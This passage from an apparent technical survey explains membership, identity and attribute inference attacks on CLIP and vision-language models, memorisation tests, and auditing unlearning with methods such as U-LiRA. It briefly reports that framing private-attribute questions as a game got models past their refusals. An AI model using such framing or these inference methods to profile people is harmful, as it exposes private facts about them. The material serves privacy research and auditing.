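The attacks described above all start from a particular image or document, but most people who suspect that a developer used their pictures can't supply the right one. Friends, employers and newspapers may have posted photographs of them that they have never seen, and the developer may have copied only a few. If 500 photographs of someone are online and a developer trained on five of them, a photograph picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of the five. Testing all 500 doesn't solve the problem, because an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members would flag about five photographs even if the developer had used none.

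Identity inference looks for any data about the person, so it can work with photographs that the developer never used, unlike set-level inference on a person's own known images. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) argue that asking about the person is closer to what privacy complaints are about, because a model can piece together knowledge of someone from scattered mentions even if it cannot reproduce any of them.

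### Matching faces to names with CLIP

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack for CLIP, using models trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned ones. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors that can be compared. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If the captions name the people in the pictures, the model can learn which name goes with which face, and may then recognise the face in a new photograph.

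The attacker needs the person's name, several photographs and the ability to query the model. The attack has five steps:

1. Make a list of candidate names that includes the real one. Hintersdorf and colleagues used 1,000 names, built from common American first names and surnames.
2. Insert each name into several templates, such as "a photo of X". They used 21.
3. For each photograph and template, find the name whose text vector is most similar to the image vector.
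4. For each template, take the name that won the most photographs.
5. Count the templates for which that name is the real one. If the count reaches a threshold $\tau$, conclude that the person was in the training data.

For photograph $x_m$ and template $p_n$, the best match among the candidate names $Z$ is

$$\hat{z}_{m,n} = \arg\max_{z \in Z}\ \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x_m),\, E_{\text{text}}(p_n(z))\big)$$

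The score $S = \sum_n \mathbb{1}[z^*_n = z_{\text{real}}]$ counts the templates for which the most frequent match, $z^*_n$, is $z_{\text{real}}$. The test classifies the person as a member when $S \ge \tau$. Hintersdorf and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, so one successful template is enough.

Suppose the attacker has 20 photographs. With one template, nine match the real name, four match another name, and the other seven each match a different name, so the real name wins. With a second template, a wrong name wins by seven photographs to five. The score is 1 and the verdict is "member".

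If a model guesses at random from a list of 1,000 names, the chance that it picks the real name for at least 11 of 20 photographs is about $1.7 \times 10^{-28}$. Hintersdorf and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that false positives are highly unlikely, but their rule doesn't require a majority. Random guesses for 20 photographs are all different 83% of the time, so a single correct guess can tie for first place. If ties are broken at random, every name is equally likely to win, so the real name wins once in 1,000 times per template, however many photographs the attacker has. With 21 templates, the chance of a false positive can reach 2.1%. Requiring a majority would make false positives from random guessing practically impossible.

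Real errors are correlated, though, because all the photographs show the same face. If the model links names to apparent age, sex or ethnicity and only five names on the list suit the person, it may give all 20 photographs the same one of those five. The chance of a false match is then nearer one in five than one in 1,000. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using candidate names that are culturally similar to the real one, which reduces this problem.

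### How many pictures the attack needs

For their controlled experiments, Hintersdorf and colleagues needed to know who was in the training data. They started with Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 2.8 million image–text pairs whose makers had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". Hintersdorf and colleagues added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities and left out 100 others. They then trained 18 CLIP models, using three designs and 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 pictures of each added person.

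With 75 pictures per person in the training data and 30 photographs for the attack, the attack had a true-positive rate above 95% and a false-positive rate below 1.8%. For one of the designs, it found about two-thirds of people with ten training pictures each, but only 24.9% of people with one. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use someone's picture, especially if the developer may have used only one or two. Using more than about 20 photographs for the attack helped little.

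In the earlier list of 10,000 people, 100 of them members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1.8% would correctly flag 95 members and wrongly flag 178 non-members. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using the attack as evidence in court, which would be safer where there are already other grounds for suspicion.

They also attacked public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs from the web. The attack identified at least 69% of the 144 people who each appeared fewer than 300 times, with no false positives. But only eight people in this test were absent from the data, because nearly every celebrity the researchers looked up was in it. With no errors among eight people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 31%, so the experiment with 100 left-out people is much better evidence.

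### Querying with text alone

To use this attack on a company's model, a person has to submit their face and name, which gives the company that information if it didn't already have it. A regulator would also have to collect photographs of everyone it wanted to check, which privacy law might forbid. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) avoids both problems by submitting only text, such as a name. "PII" stands for personally identifiable information, and contrastive models are trained, like CLIP, to match pairs.

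Their method, UMID, needs gradients from both encoders, so in practice the auditor must have the model's weights. The auditor starts with an image of random noise and changes it in 1,000 small steps, each of which moves its vector closer to the vector of the person's name. The auditor repeats this from many random starting images. If $v_t$ is the text vector, $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the final image vectors and $\bar{v}$ is their mean, the method computes

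$$S_n = v_t \cdot \bar{v}, \qquad D_n^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v_i - \bar{v} \rVert^2$$

$S_n$ measures how closely the images match the name, and $D_n^2$ measures how much the images differ from each other. If every run ends at the same vector, $D_n^2$ is 0. If half the runs end at one unit vector and half at another perpendicular to it, $D_n^2$ is 0.5. A name from the training data is assumed to give a closer match and less variation.

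The auditor runs the same procedure on 100 strings of gibberish, which certainly weren't in the training data, to learn what scores to expect for names that weren't in it either. *Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection* (2024) had already used this kind of reference for models that match speech with text. The auditor then fits four anomaly detectors to the gibberish scores, and UMID labels a name a member if at least three of them flag its scores as unusual.

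Cheng and colleagues tested this on CLIP models trained with 100 celebrities and without 100 others. Using text alone, UMID had the following accuracy:

| Image encoder | One photo per person | 75 photos per person |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 68.4% | 69.5% |

The method works much less well on ViT-B/32, the only transformer of the three. Even on ResNet-50, the reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 16% of non-members. On the list of 10,000, it would correctly flag 98 people and wrongly flag about 1,540. In a separate test where 10% of the people were members, Cheng and colleagues report that it caught 90% of members and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of non-members.

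Surprisingly, UMID detects people with 75 photographs in the training data hardly better than people with one, although the same increase raised the older face-matching attack's true-positive rate from about 25% to over 95%. This is possibly because UMID mainly detects whether a name was in the text encoder's training data, and a single caption may be enough for that. The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven. The face-matching attack caught about 40% of members when Cheng and colleagues gave it three photographs per person, but its inventors normally used up to 30.

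The reported speed is doubtful too. With 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, UMID would need 100,000 gradient steps per name, but the paper reports about 0.63 seconds on four consumer graphics cards. Those cards could not run a ResNet-50 anywhere near that fast, so the reported time probably excludes most of the computation.

### Other reasons for a correct name

A model that matches a face to the right name may have learned the match from pictures other than the ones in dispute. For instance, it could have learned a politician's face from press photographs in the base model's training data. Running the test on the base model as well, as recommended earlier, would show this. Hintersdorf and colleagues addressed this by searching Conceptual Captions with a face-recognition model and choosing the 200 celebrities it found least often. The search could miss pictures, but names had been removed from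 the captions, so any remaining pictures were unlikely to have taught the models to match names to faces.

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning doesn't show which of two possible sources a model learned from if both are in the same training set. A person could prepare for this by publishing photographs in only one place under an invented name. If a model later identifies their face by that name, it probably learned the name from that source, directly or through a copy.

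A famous namesake can cause a different error, because a model that has seen a name thousands of times may favour it for many faces, including that of an unknown person with the same name. To check for this, the auditor can keep the same list of names and submit photographs of other people of similar age and appearance. If the model often chooses the name for them too, choosing it for the right person is only weak evidence that the person was in the training data. This check also helps with lookalikes if some of the other people closely resemble the person and none of them was in the training data.

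The text-only attack uses only the name, so it has no such check. It can show at most that somebody called Anna Schmidt was in the data. Adding a home town or employer to the query might narrow this down, if the captions contained those details.

The list of names can also include controls. In *NAMESAKES*, a study of image generators, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) paired the names of 1,269 public figures with invented near-misses, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They generated four pictures for each name and scored how consistent and distinctive the faces were. On one model, SDXL-Base, the scores separated real names from near-misses with an AUC of 0.859, or 0.947 for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, the AUCs on the four models tested were between 0.41 and 0.56, so a name did not score high just because it was real. In a test of CLIP, near-misses would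 show whether a face matches one exact name or any name that looks like it.

An auditor who tries only a person's legal name may also miss that they were in the training data, because their pictures may be captioned with a nickname or a former surname. Similarly, in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) suspect that CLIP may still link someone to a second name, such as a film role, after a developer has removed the first.

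### Models that answer in text

An auditor can ask a VLM that writes answers to name the person in a photograph. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 with LoRA on pictures and descriptions of ten people, with about 25 images of each person split between training and testing. The model identified the people in unseen photographs 94% to 95% of the time. This shows that fine-tuning can teach a VLM to recognise someone from a few pictures, but the researchers report no false-positive rate for people left out of the training data.

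Such a rate matters because a model fine-tuned on ten people may use their names for strangers. Miao and colleagues noticed that when images were heavily blurred, the model tended to repeat what it had learned regardless of what they showed. If one of the ten people is called Maya, the model might also correctly name a different Maya who was left out of the fine-tuning data. Using full names and including photographs of strangers would make the test more reliable.

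If a model correctly names a person in a photograph, that is evidence that its training data contained something about the person, but not necessarily an image. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 100 synthetic people with invented names, so the model could not have known them already. A model trained on pictures named every person correctly from a new picture. A model trained only on written descriptions named 35% of them, compared with 1% for random guessing. The researchers generated each person's pictures and descriptions from a fixed set of features that included clothes and hairstyle. Real people change clothes between photographs, so the 35% figure may be lower for them.

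A model's refusal to name someone does not show whether that person was in the training data. *MMPB* (2025) reproduces GPT-4o's explanation that developers train such models to avoid linking names and faces even when the models could do so. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but a model trained to refuse would do so for members and non-members alike. An auditor with access to token probabilities could instead compare the probability of the real name with those of the other candidates, which would make the test more like the one for CLIP.

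Zhu and Yang tested a method for text-only models that needs neither a face nor token probabilities. They give the model a name with 20 related names as clues, ask who the person is, and repeat the question with the clues in a different order. Consistent answers suggest membership. The method reached an AUC of 0.97 on OpenLLaMA-7B, but differences in the clues may explain much of that score. Each member's clues all came from one Wikipedia page, while non-members were made up by joining halves of two real names, and each of their clues came from a different page. Coherent clues could produce consistent answers even about someone who was not in the training data. The study had no control group of real people who were absent from the training data but whose clues belonged together.

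None of these experiments used medical scans. The attack on CLIP would probably fail against a model from a clinic that removed patients' names before training, because it detects a learned link between a face and a name, and a chest X-ray with an anonymised report contains neither. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that other details, such as a person's occupation or place of residence, could replace the name, but they did not test this.

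## Inferring a person's private attributes

An attacker who knows that the clinic treated someone may want to know what for. Suppose they give the fine-tuned model the patient's chest X-ray, ask for the diagnosis, and get the right answer, emphysema. The model may have answered correctly because the X-ray shows the disease, because the patient is a 70-year-old smoker and emphysema is common in that group, or because it memorised the diagnosis from the patient's record.

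The patient loses privacy in every case, but only memorisation leaks the training data, and unlearning the record can undo only memorisation.

### Isolating what the model memorised

To separate memorisation from the other two explanations, an auditor can compare what happens with and without the record:

$$\text{leakage} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{record in training data}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{record left out})$$

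Suppose the fine-tuned model names the correct diagnosis for 60% of the patients it was trained on, and a model trained the same way, but without those patients, does so for 20% of them. The difference of 40 percentage points is leakage. If always guessing the most common diagnosis would be right for 12%, population statistics explain 12 of the remaining 20 points, and reading the X-rays explains the other 8.

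Using the base model for the comparison can overstate leakage, although it avoids training another model. Fine-tuning on other patients makes a model better at diagnosis in general. If the base model is right for 8% of these patients, subtracting its score gives 52 points, but 12 of those come from this general improvement and not from the patients' own records.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of this measure called attribute advantage, which keeps the model fixed and subtracts the attacker's success rate on the general population from the success rate on people in the training data. If the training data are a random sample of that population, the two versions agree on average. Otherwise, a distribution shift can look like leakage, as it can in membership inference. For example, a clinic that trained on textbook cases and tested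 on harder ones would find a gap even if its model had memorised nothing.

They also considered comparing the attacker with someone who has no access to the model and makes the best possible guess from population statistics. They preferred not to, because a more accurate model would then appear to leak more even if it had only learned a general trend.

Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can increase attribute advantage by deliberately giving wrong answers. Suppose a fracture is obvious on everyone's X-ray and the attacker can tell members from non-members. The attacker can get the maximum score by answering correctly for members and wrongly for everyone else, even though the model disclosed no diagnosis. They argue that this still indicates a loss of privacy, because the attacker must have detected membership. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by asking both models the same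 questions and scoring the answers by the same rule.

They prove that attribute advantage implies membership advantage, but do not prove the converse. Someone who already knows a patient's diagnosis can ask the model for it and treat a right answer as a sign of membership. In the example above, this test has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. In the earlier list of 10,000 people, 100 of them members, it would flag 60 members and 1,980 non-members.

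Leakage also depends on how easy the fact is to infer without the record. Yeom and colleagues show this for an attack on linear regression, in which the attacker knows the true outcome for a person and everything else except one attribute with two equally likely values. The attacker tries both values and keeps the one that brings the model's prediction closer to the true outcome. If $\tau$ is how far the attribute shifts the prediction, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of the model's errors on the training data and on the population, the advantage is

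$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_S}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_D}\right)\right]$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With $\sigma_S = 1$ and $\sigma_D = 2$, the advantage is 9 points at $\tau = 1$ and 16 points at $\tau = 3$. At $\tau = 10$ it is below 1 point, because the attacker guesses almost everyone's attribute correctly, whether or not they were in the training data.

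### The imputation objection

Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey records by imputation, estimating a missing value from the known ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argued that most attribute attacks do the same thing in a more complicated way. They compared attacks on classifiers trained on census records or Texas hospital records with a neural network that imputed the missing value without access to the classifier. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

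| Method | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospital | Ethnicity, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Best attack using the model's output | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The best attack multiplies the imputed probability of each value by the model's confidence in the correct output, so much of its accuracy comes from imputation. Two attacks that used the confidence alone inferred race correctly only 6% of the time, because they did not account for how common each value is.

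Access to the model helped more when the attacker knew little about the population. In another experiment, the attacker picked the 100 hospital patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The columns show how many records the attacker had from the same population, and the cells show how many of the 100 picks were right.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
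| Attack using the model's output | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The attack on the weights looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the attribute. It doubled the success rate of an attacker with 50 records, but Jayaraman and Evans conclude that this advantage came from what the model had learned about the population. The risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data. Differential privacy did not prevent the attack, because these patterns come from thousands of records rather than any single one.

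They count such inferences as a privacy risk, while Yeom and colleagues attribute them to patterns that exist regardless of the model. Both views are reasonable, but they call for different remedies. If the clinic's model has learned that most men from one street near an old shipyard have asbestosis, it exposes a neighbour who has never been to the clinic, and he can't ask the clinic to unlearn his record because it doesn't have one.

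### What a picture reveals without any memory of the person

A VLM can also infer facts about a person from a picture of their home or belongings. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected pictures from Reddit, most of them without people in them, and labelled them with 554 facts about the people who posted them, such as age, income and location. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant was in Wisconsin.

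The best of the seven VLMs tested inferred 77.6% of the private attributes correctly. Some models refused up to 54.5% of plainly worded questions, but a prompt that presented the task as a game got around the refusals. Letting GPT-4V zoom in on promising details raised its accuracy on exact locations from 59.2% to 65.8%. The models were 480 times faster than human annotators and about 117 times cheaper.

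Annotators labelled only what they could work out from a picture themselves, with the help of web searches, and dropped any label that the poster's comments contradicted. The 77.6% is therefore not the chance that an ordinary photograph reveals a private fact. But accuracy rose with a model's general ability, so newer models probably do better on the same pictures.

An attacker with several photographs of a person can look for patterns across them. For *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each supplied ten photographs and reported 12 facts about themselves, including health, income and personality type. Their system, HolmesEye, uses a VLM to describe each photograph and then compare the photographs in groups of three. A language model combines the findings, queries the VLM about anything still missing, and writes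 a profile of the person.

HolmesEye was on average 10.8% more accurate than earlier methods, and it outperformed people by 15.0% on abstract attributes such as personality. It took about 3.5 minutes per profile, compared with 11.5 minutes for a person. The volunteers had chosen photographs that subtly reflected the attributes being inferred, and some had replaced their own photographs with similar public ones, so a random photo album would probably reveal less.

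Neither experiment compared models trained with and without the people's data, so neither can measure leakage from the training data. The visible clues are enough to explain most of the successes, and they would work equally well on someone whose pictures no developer had used for training.

### The déjà vu test

To measure memorisation in contrastive models such as CLIP, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, asked whether a training image's caption could reveal objects that the caption doesn't mention. CLIP produces vectors instead of text, so the test uses a public image collection to find out what a vector represents:

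1. Split a dataset at random into two parts that don't overlap, and train one model on each.
2. Take a caption from the first part. The model trained on that part is the target, and the other is the reference.
3. With each model, find the public images whose vectors are closest to the caption's vector.
4. List the objects in those images and count how many also appear in the original training image.
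5. Subtract the reference model's result from the target's.

Suppose a photograph captioned "dinner at home" shows five kinds of object, including a wheelchair. If the public images that the target model places closest to the caption contain four of the five, and the reference model's contain two, the target recovers 80% of the kinds of object and the reference 40%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Subtracting the reference's score removes the contribution of objects that both models can guess from the word "dinner", such as plates and glasses.

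In models trained on 10 million image–text pairs for 200 epochs, the share of images for which the target recovered more objects than the reference was 9.2 percentage points larger than the share for which it recovered fewer. This figure is a difference between two shares and ignores the size of each gap, so it doesn't mean that the target had memorised 9.2% of the images. Memorisation decreased as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Hiding a random 30% of the caption tokens during training cut the difference from 9.2 to 3.8 points and lowered accuracy on a standard image classification test from 25.2% to 24.1%.

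Leakage was very uneven. For the ten captions closest to any public image, the gap between the target and reference models exceeded 0.3 in precision, recall or both combined. Jayaraman and colleagues also ranked images by how many objects the target model got right, and found large gaps at the top of that ranking too. This ranking exaggerates the gap because it selects images on which the target model did well, partly by luck.

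The test needs the training data and a second model, so it suits a developer better than an outsider. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found ways to estimate what correlations alone would reveal without training a reference model. They report that open-source models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that counting objects misses other things a model can memorise, such as the objects' positions in the picture, and proposes a measure based directly on the model's vectors.

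### Tests on fine-tuned models that answer in text

An auditor can apply the same with-and-without comparison to a VLM that answers questions. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three kinds of model on questions about scanned documents. They covered the answer in a training document with a blank box and repeated the question. They counted the answer as memorised if the model still answered correctly and a model trained without the test examples did not.

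Of 4,654 answers tested, Donut, a small document model, had memorised 63 when trained at the highest image resolution and 756 at the lowest. It probably memorised more at low resolution because a model that can't read the small print has to memorise answers to reduce its loss. The memorised answers included names, travel destinations and ticket numbers, some of which occurred only once in the training data. PaLI-3, the largest of the models, gave few memorised answers at high resolution. The comparison model also got most of PaLI-3's correct answers right.

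When only two models are compared, luck can look like memorisation. If two models that never trained on a set of records each get 20% of the answers right independently, the first will get 16% of the answers right that the second gets wrong. To check for this, Pinto and colleagues trained models on 50 different random selections of the data, so that each test example was included in 25 selections and left out of 25. Most of the answers they had counted as memorised were produced almost only by models that had trained on them.

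The wording of the question mattered more than the document. Donut still gave 4 memorised answers and Pix2Struct, the third model, gave 21 when they received the original question with an unrelated document. Neither model gave any when it received an unrelated question with the original document. This is a problem for the clinic, because anyone can guess a question such as "What is the diagnosis?".

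Wen and colleagues gave each of 100 synthetic people a random three-digit "favourite number", so that a model could not deduce it or guess it from population statistics. They trained Gemma-3-4B to name people from pictures and to give the number for each name. When they showed it a new picture and asked for the number, it was right 65% of the time, although no training example had linked a picture to a number. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so practically all of the correct answers are leakage. A clinic that keeps diagnoses out of its image captions could therefore still expose them if it also trains the model on text that links patients' names to diagnoses.

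In another experiment, they printed each person's number on their training pictures but trained the model only to name the person. Asking the model for a number afterwards almost never worked. But after 100 epochs of training, the loss on the name distinguished pictures with the right number from pictures with another person's number, with an AUC of about 0.7. If that holds for any single picture, about 300 of 1,000 possible numbers would give a lower loss than the right one. An attacker who had narrowed the choice to two numbers would pick the right one about 70% of the time.

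Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL on images stamped with irrelevant user names and ID numbers. After a single epoch, direct questions did not reveal these details, but classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell the five sets of details used in training from five others. A classifier can learn to recognise ten names from the activations of any model that can read, so the evidence comes from the comparison with models fine-tuned on unstamped images. A control model fine-tuned on images stamped with a third set of names would have been more convincing, because it would show whether stamped text in general had the same effect.

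Text-only models can also memorise personal data that developers never trained them to produce, according to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). A patient's name in the clinic's question may therefore be at risk even if the loss covers only the answer.

Two other recent studies of text models refine the measurement. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, compare the probability a model gives each token with the probability given by a reference model trained on the other half of the same dataset. They found that memorisation keeps growing well after validation loss reaches its minimum, and is worse for small datasets. Penalising the model during training whenever its probabilities exceeded the reference model's brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model, with little loss of performance. *Clinically Grounded Privacy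 Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) measures whether a model discloses a diagnosis in any wording, and separates text that reveals something about a patient from phrases that many records share. Both features of this test are needed for a radiology VLM, which can reveal a disease without quoting the report, and can also repeat stock phrases such as "no acute findings" that disclose nothing about the patient.

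### Combining the routes, and what unlearning leaves behind

An attacker doesn't have to care which route an answer came from, and can combine them. Suppose that 10% of people like the patient have sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9. The X-ray shows a pattern that is four times as common in people with the disease, which raises the probability to 31%. The clinic's model then answers "sarcoidosis". Among members whose X-rays look like this one, it gives that answer five times as often when the record contains the diagnosis as when it doesn't. Multiplying the odds again gives

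$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 5 = 2.2$$

or a probability of 69%. The last factor applies only if the patient was in the training data. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and the model's answer for non-members depends only on the X-ray, the factor shrinks from 5 to 3 and the probability to 57%. A successful membership or identity inference would bring it back up towards 69%.

Perfect unlearning would remove the last factor and leave the attacker at 31%. In the earlier example, it would cut the share of correct diagnoses from 60% to 20%. For a disease that is obvious on the X-ray, it would change almost nothing. The remaining training data can also help reveal an attribute, for example if it includes a brother with the same inherited disease. To see the effect of unlearning more clearly, some researchers teach VLMs fictitious patient and criminal records, but even some of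 those attributes remain recoverable after unlearning.

Protecting facts that are visible in a picture means changing the picture or keeping it private. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, make small changes to an image's pixels so that a VLM declines private questions about it but still answers ordinary ones. On 522 everyday photographs, three VLMs answered 77% to 94% of private questions before the changes and 14% to 25% after. The share of ordinary questions they answered fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The method calculates the changes from a VLM's gradients, and someone who posts a photograph usually can't know which VLM an attacker will use. The method also can't protect copies an attacker already has.

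## Using membership inference to test unlearning

After running an unlearning method on a patient's records, the clinic needs to know whether it worked. Membership inference is a more general check than asking the model for the patient's diagnosis, which doesn't settle the question because even the retain-only model would sometimes be right. If an attacker can tell that the model was once trained on the records, either they still influence the model or the unlearning itself changed the model in a detectable way.

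### The unlearning game

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapt the usual membership game to this purpose. The challenger trains a model and runs the unlearning method on a forget set before flipping the coin. The attacker then gets either an example from the forget set or a fresh example from the same source. The attacker knows the training recipe and the unlearning method, can query the unlearned model, and has to guess which kind of example it is. (An attacker who also holds the original model has an easier task.)

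If the forget set is a random sample of the data, no attack on the retain-only model can do better than 50% in this game, because that model trained on neither the forget set nor the examples it is compared with. Real forget sets are rarely random. One patient's X-rays may be unusually clear, and an attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership might flag 60% of them on a model that never trained on them. The attack should then also flag 60% of them on the unlearned model. A rate of 30% would be too low, and an attacker could learn to look for that.

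### From attack results to a bound on ε

The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning limits how much likelier any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining. An attack result can therefore disprove a claimed ε. Take one patient's report, and let the attacker examine a model and declare it "unlearned" (it once had the report) or "retain-only" (it never did). The true-positive rate is the probability of the verdict "unlearned" when the model really is unlearned, and the false-positive rate is the probability of that verdict for a retain-only model. Since the verdict is itself an outcome,

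$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

With δ = 0, an attack with a 20% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. The true-negative and false-negative rates give a second lower bound, ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.2. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) calculate both bounds and keep the larger.

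Many experiments instead measure false positives by testing the unlearned model on fresh examples, without using a retain-only model. If the forgotten and fresh examples are random draws from the same source, a lower bound on ε still follows. But deriving it uses the guarantee twice, once to get from the unlearned model to the retain-only model and once to get back, so the same two rates imply only that ε is at least 1.5.

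Sampling error weakens the bound further. If the 20% and the 1% each came from 1,000 trials, the true rates could plausibly be 17.6% and 1.8%, which would lower the bound from 3.0 to about 2.3. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, note that with ten runs, even an attack that makes no mistakes gives a bound of zero. If the runs are split evenly, there are five of each kind, and five correct verdicts out of five are compatible with a true error rate of up to 52%.

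Their solution is to get thousands of guesses out of each run. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, they chose 4,500 candidate images, trained a model on a random half of them along with the retain set, and then unlearned that half. The attacker guessed, for 3,000 of the candidates, whether the model had trained on them. Ten such runs gave lower bounds on ε of about 80 for two common methods, raising the loss on the forget set and continuing to train on the retain set. The bound was 142.5 for a method whose mathematical guarantee assumes a simpler kind of loss than neural networks have. These figures are for removing about 2,250 images at once, so they don't measure how exposed any single image is.

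The audit's bounds on ε were much lower, often near zero, for methods whose guarantees do hold for these models. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the bound for one method stayed near zero even when the researchers set it to allow an ε of 100,000. Either that method unlearns far better than its guarantee requires, or the audit has little power against it.

### Population attacks

Most papers on unlearning use a population attack, which applies the same decision rule to every example. A typical version records the unlearned model's loss on half of the forget set and on an equal number of test examples, trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups, and measures its accuracy on the other half. Another version trains the classifier to separate retained examples from test examples, then counts how many forgotten examples it labels as members. Both take little compute because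 they need no shadow models.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Cross-Modal Stability for Visual Unlearning in Multimodal Scenarios*, used a population attack on small models that classify a picture and a sound together. They report the member prediction rate, the share of forgotten examples that the attack labels as members, and treat a lower rate as better. On a dataset of handwritten and spoken digits, with 5% of the pictures to forget, their own method had the lowest rate, 53.5%, compared with 64.0% for the retrained model. If methods are instead judged by their distance from the retrained model, theirs is off by 10.5 points, while NegGrad+, an older method that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, is off by only 1.3. The method with the second-lowest rate, 55.2%, had also cut the model's test accuracy to 53%, compared with 71% for the retrained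 model, so damaging a model evidently lowers the rate too.

A population attack can also fail to detect data that a model has clearly memorised. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) fine-tuned the VLM BakLLaVA on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images, 100 of which formed the forget set. Before any unlearning, the model answered all 100 correctly, compared with 80 for a retain-only model. Their attack scored 0.01 on the original model and 0.19 on the retain-only one, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Chance could explain part of the 0.19, since the forget set is small. The 0.01 is a bigger problem, because an attack that can't detect the data before unlearning gives no information when it fails afterwards. Auditors should therefore try their attack on the original model first.

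Across 234 unlearned VLMs, Khan and colleagues found no reliable relation between the attack's score and how far a model's accuracy was from that of the retain-only model. The correlation was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.06.

### U-LiRA, a separate test for each example

A per-example attack asks what score this particular example should get if the model had unlearned it, and what score it should get if the model had never seen it. Hayes and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, to answer this, and named the result U-LiRA. For an example with image $x$ and correct label $y$, it works as follows:

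1. Draw many random training sets that include the example. Train a shadow model on each, then apply the unlearning method to the example.
2. Train a second group of shadow models on the same sets without the example.
3. For every shadow model, record the probability $p$ that it gives to $y$, rescaled as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the scores closer to a normal distribution.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the unlearned models, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and another to the scores of the retrained models, with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$.
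5. Get the score $o$ of the model under audit and calculate the membership probability:

$$P(\text{member}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\ \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\ \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\ \mu_r, \sigma_r^2)}$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $o$. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the attack classifies the example as part of the training data.

Suppose the scores for an X-ray are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 2 for the unlearned models and mean 1 for the retrained models. If the audited model scores 2.5, the heights of the two curves at that score are 0.352 and 0.130, so the membership probability is 0.352/(0.352 + 0.130), or 0.73.

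The table adds two more X-rays, again with standard deviations of 1.

| X-ray | Mean if unlearned | Mean if never seen | Observed score | Membership probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary | 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.38 |
| Unlearned too strongly | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.73 |

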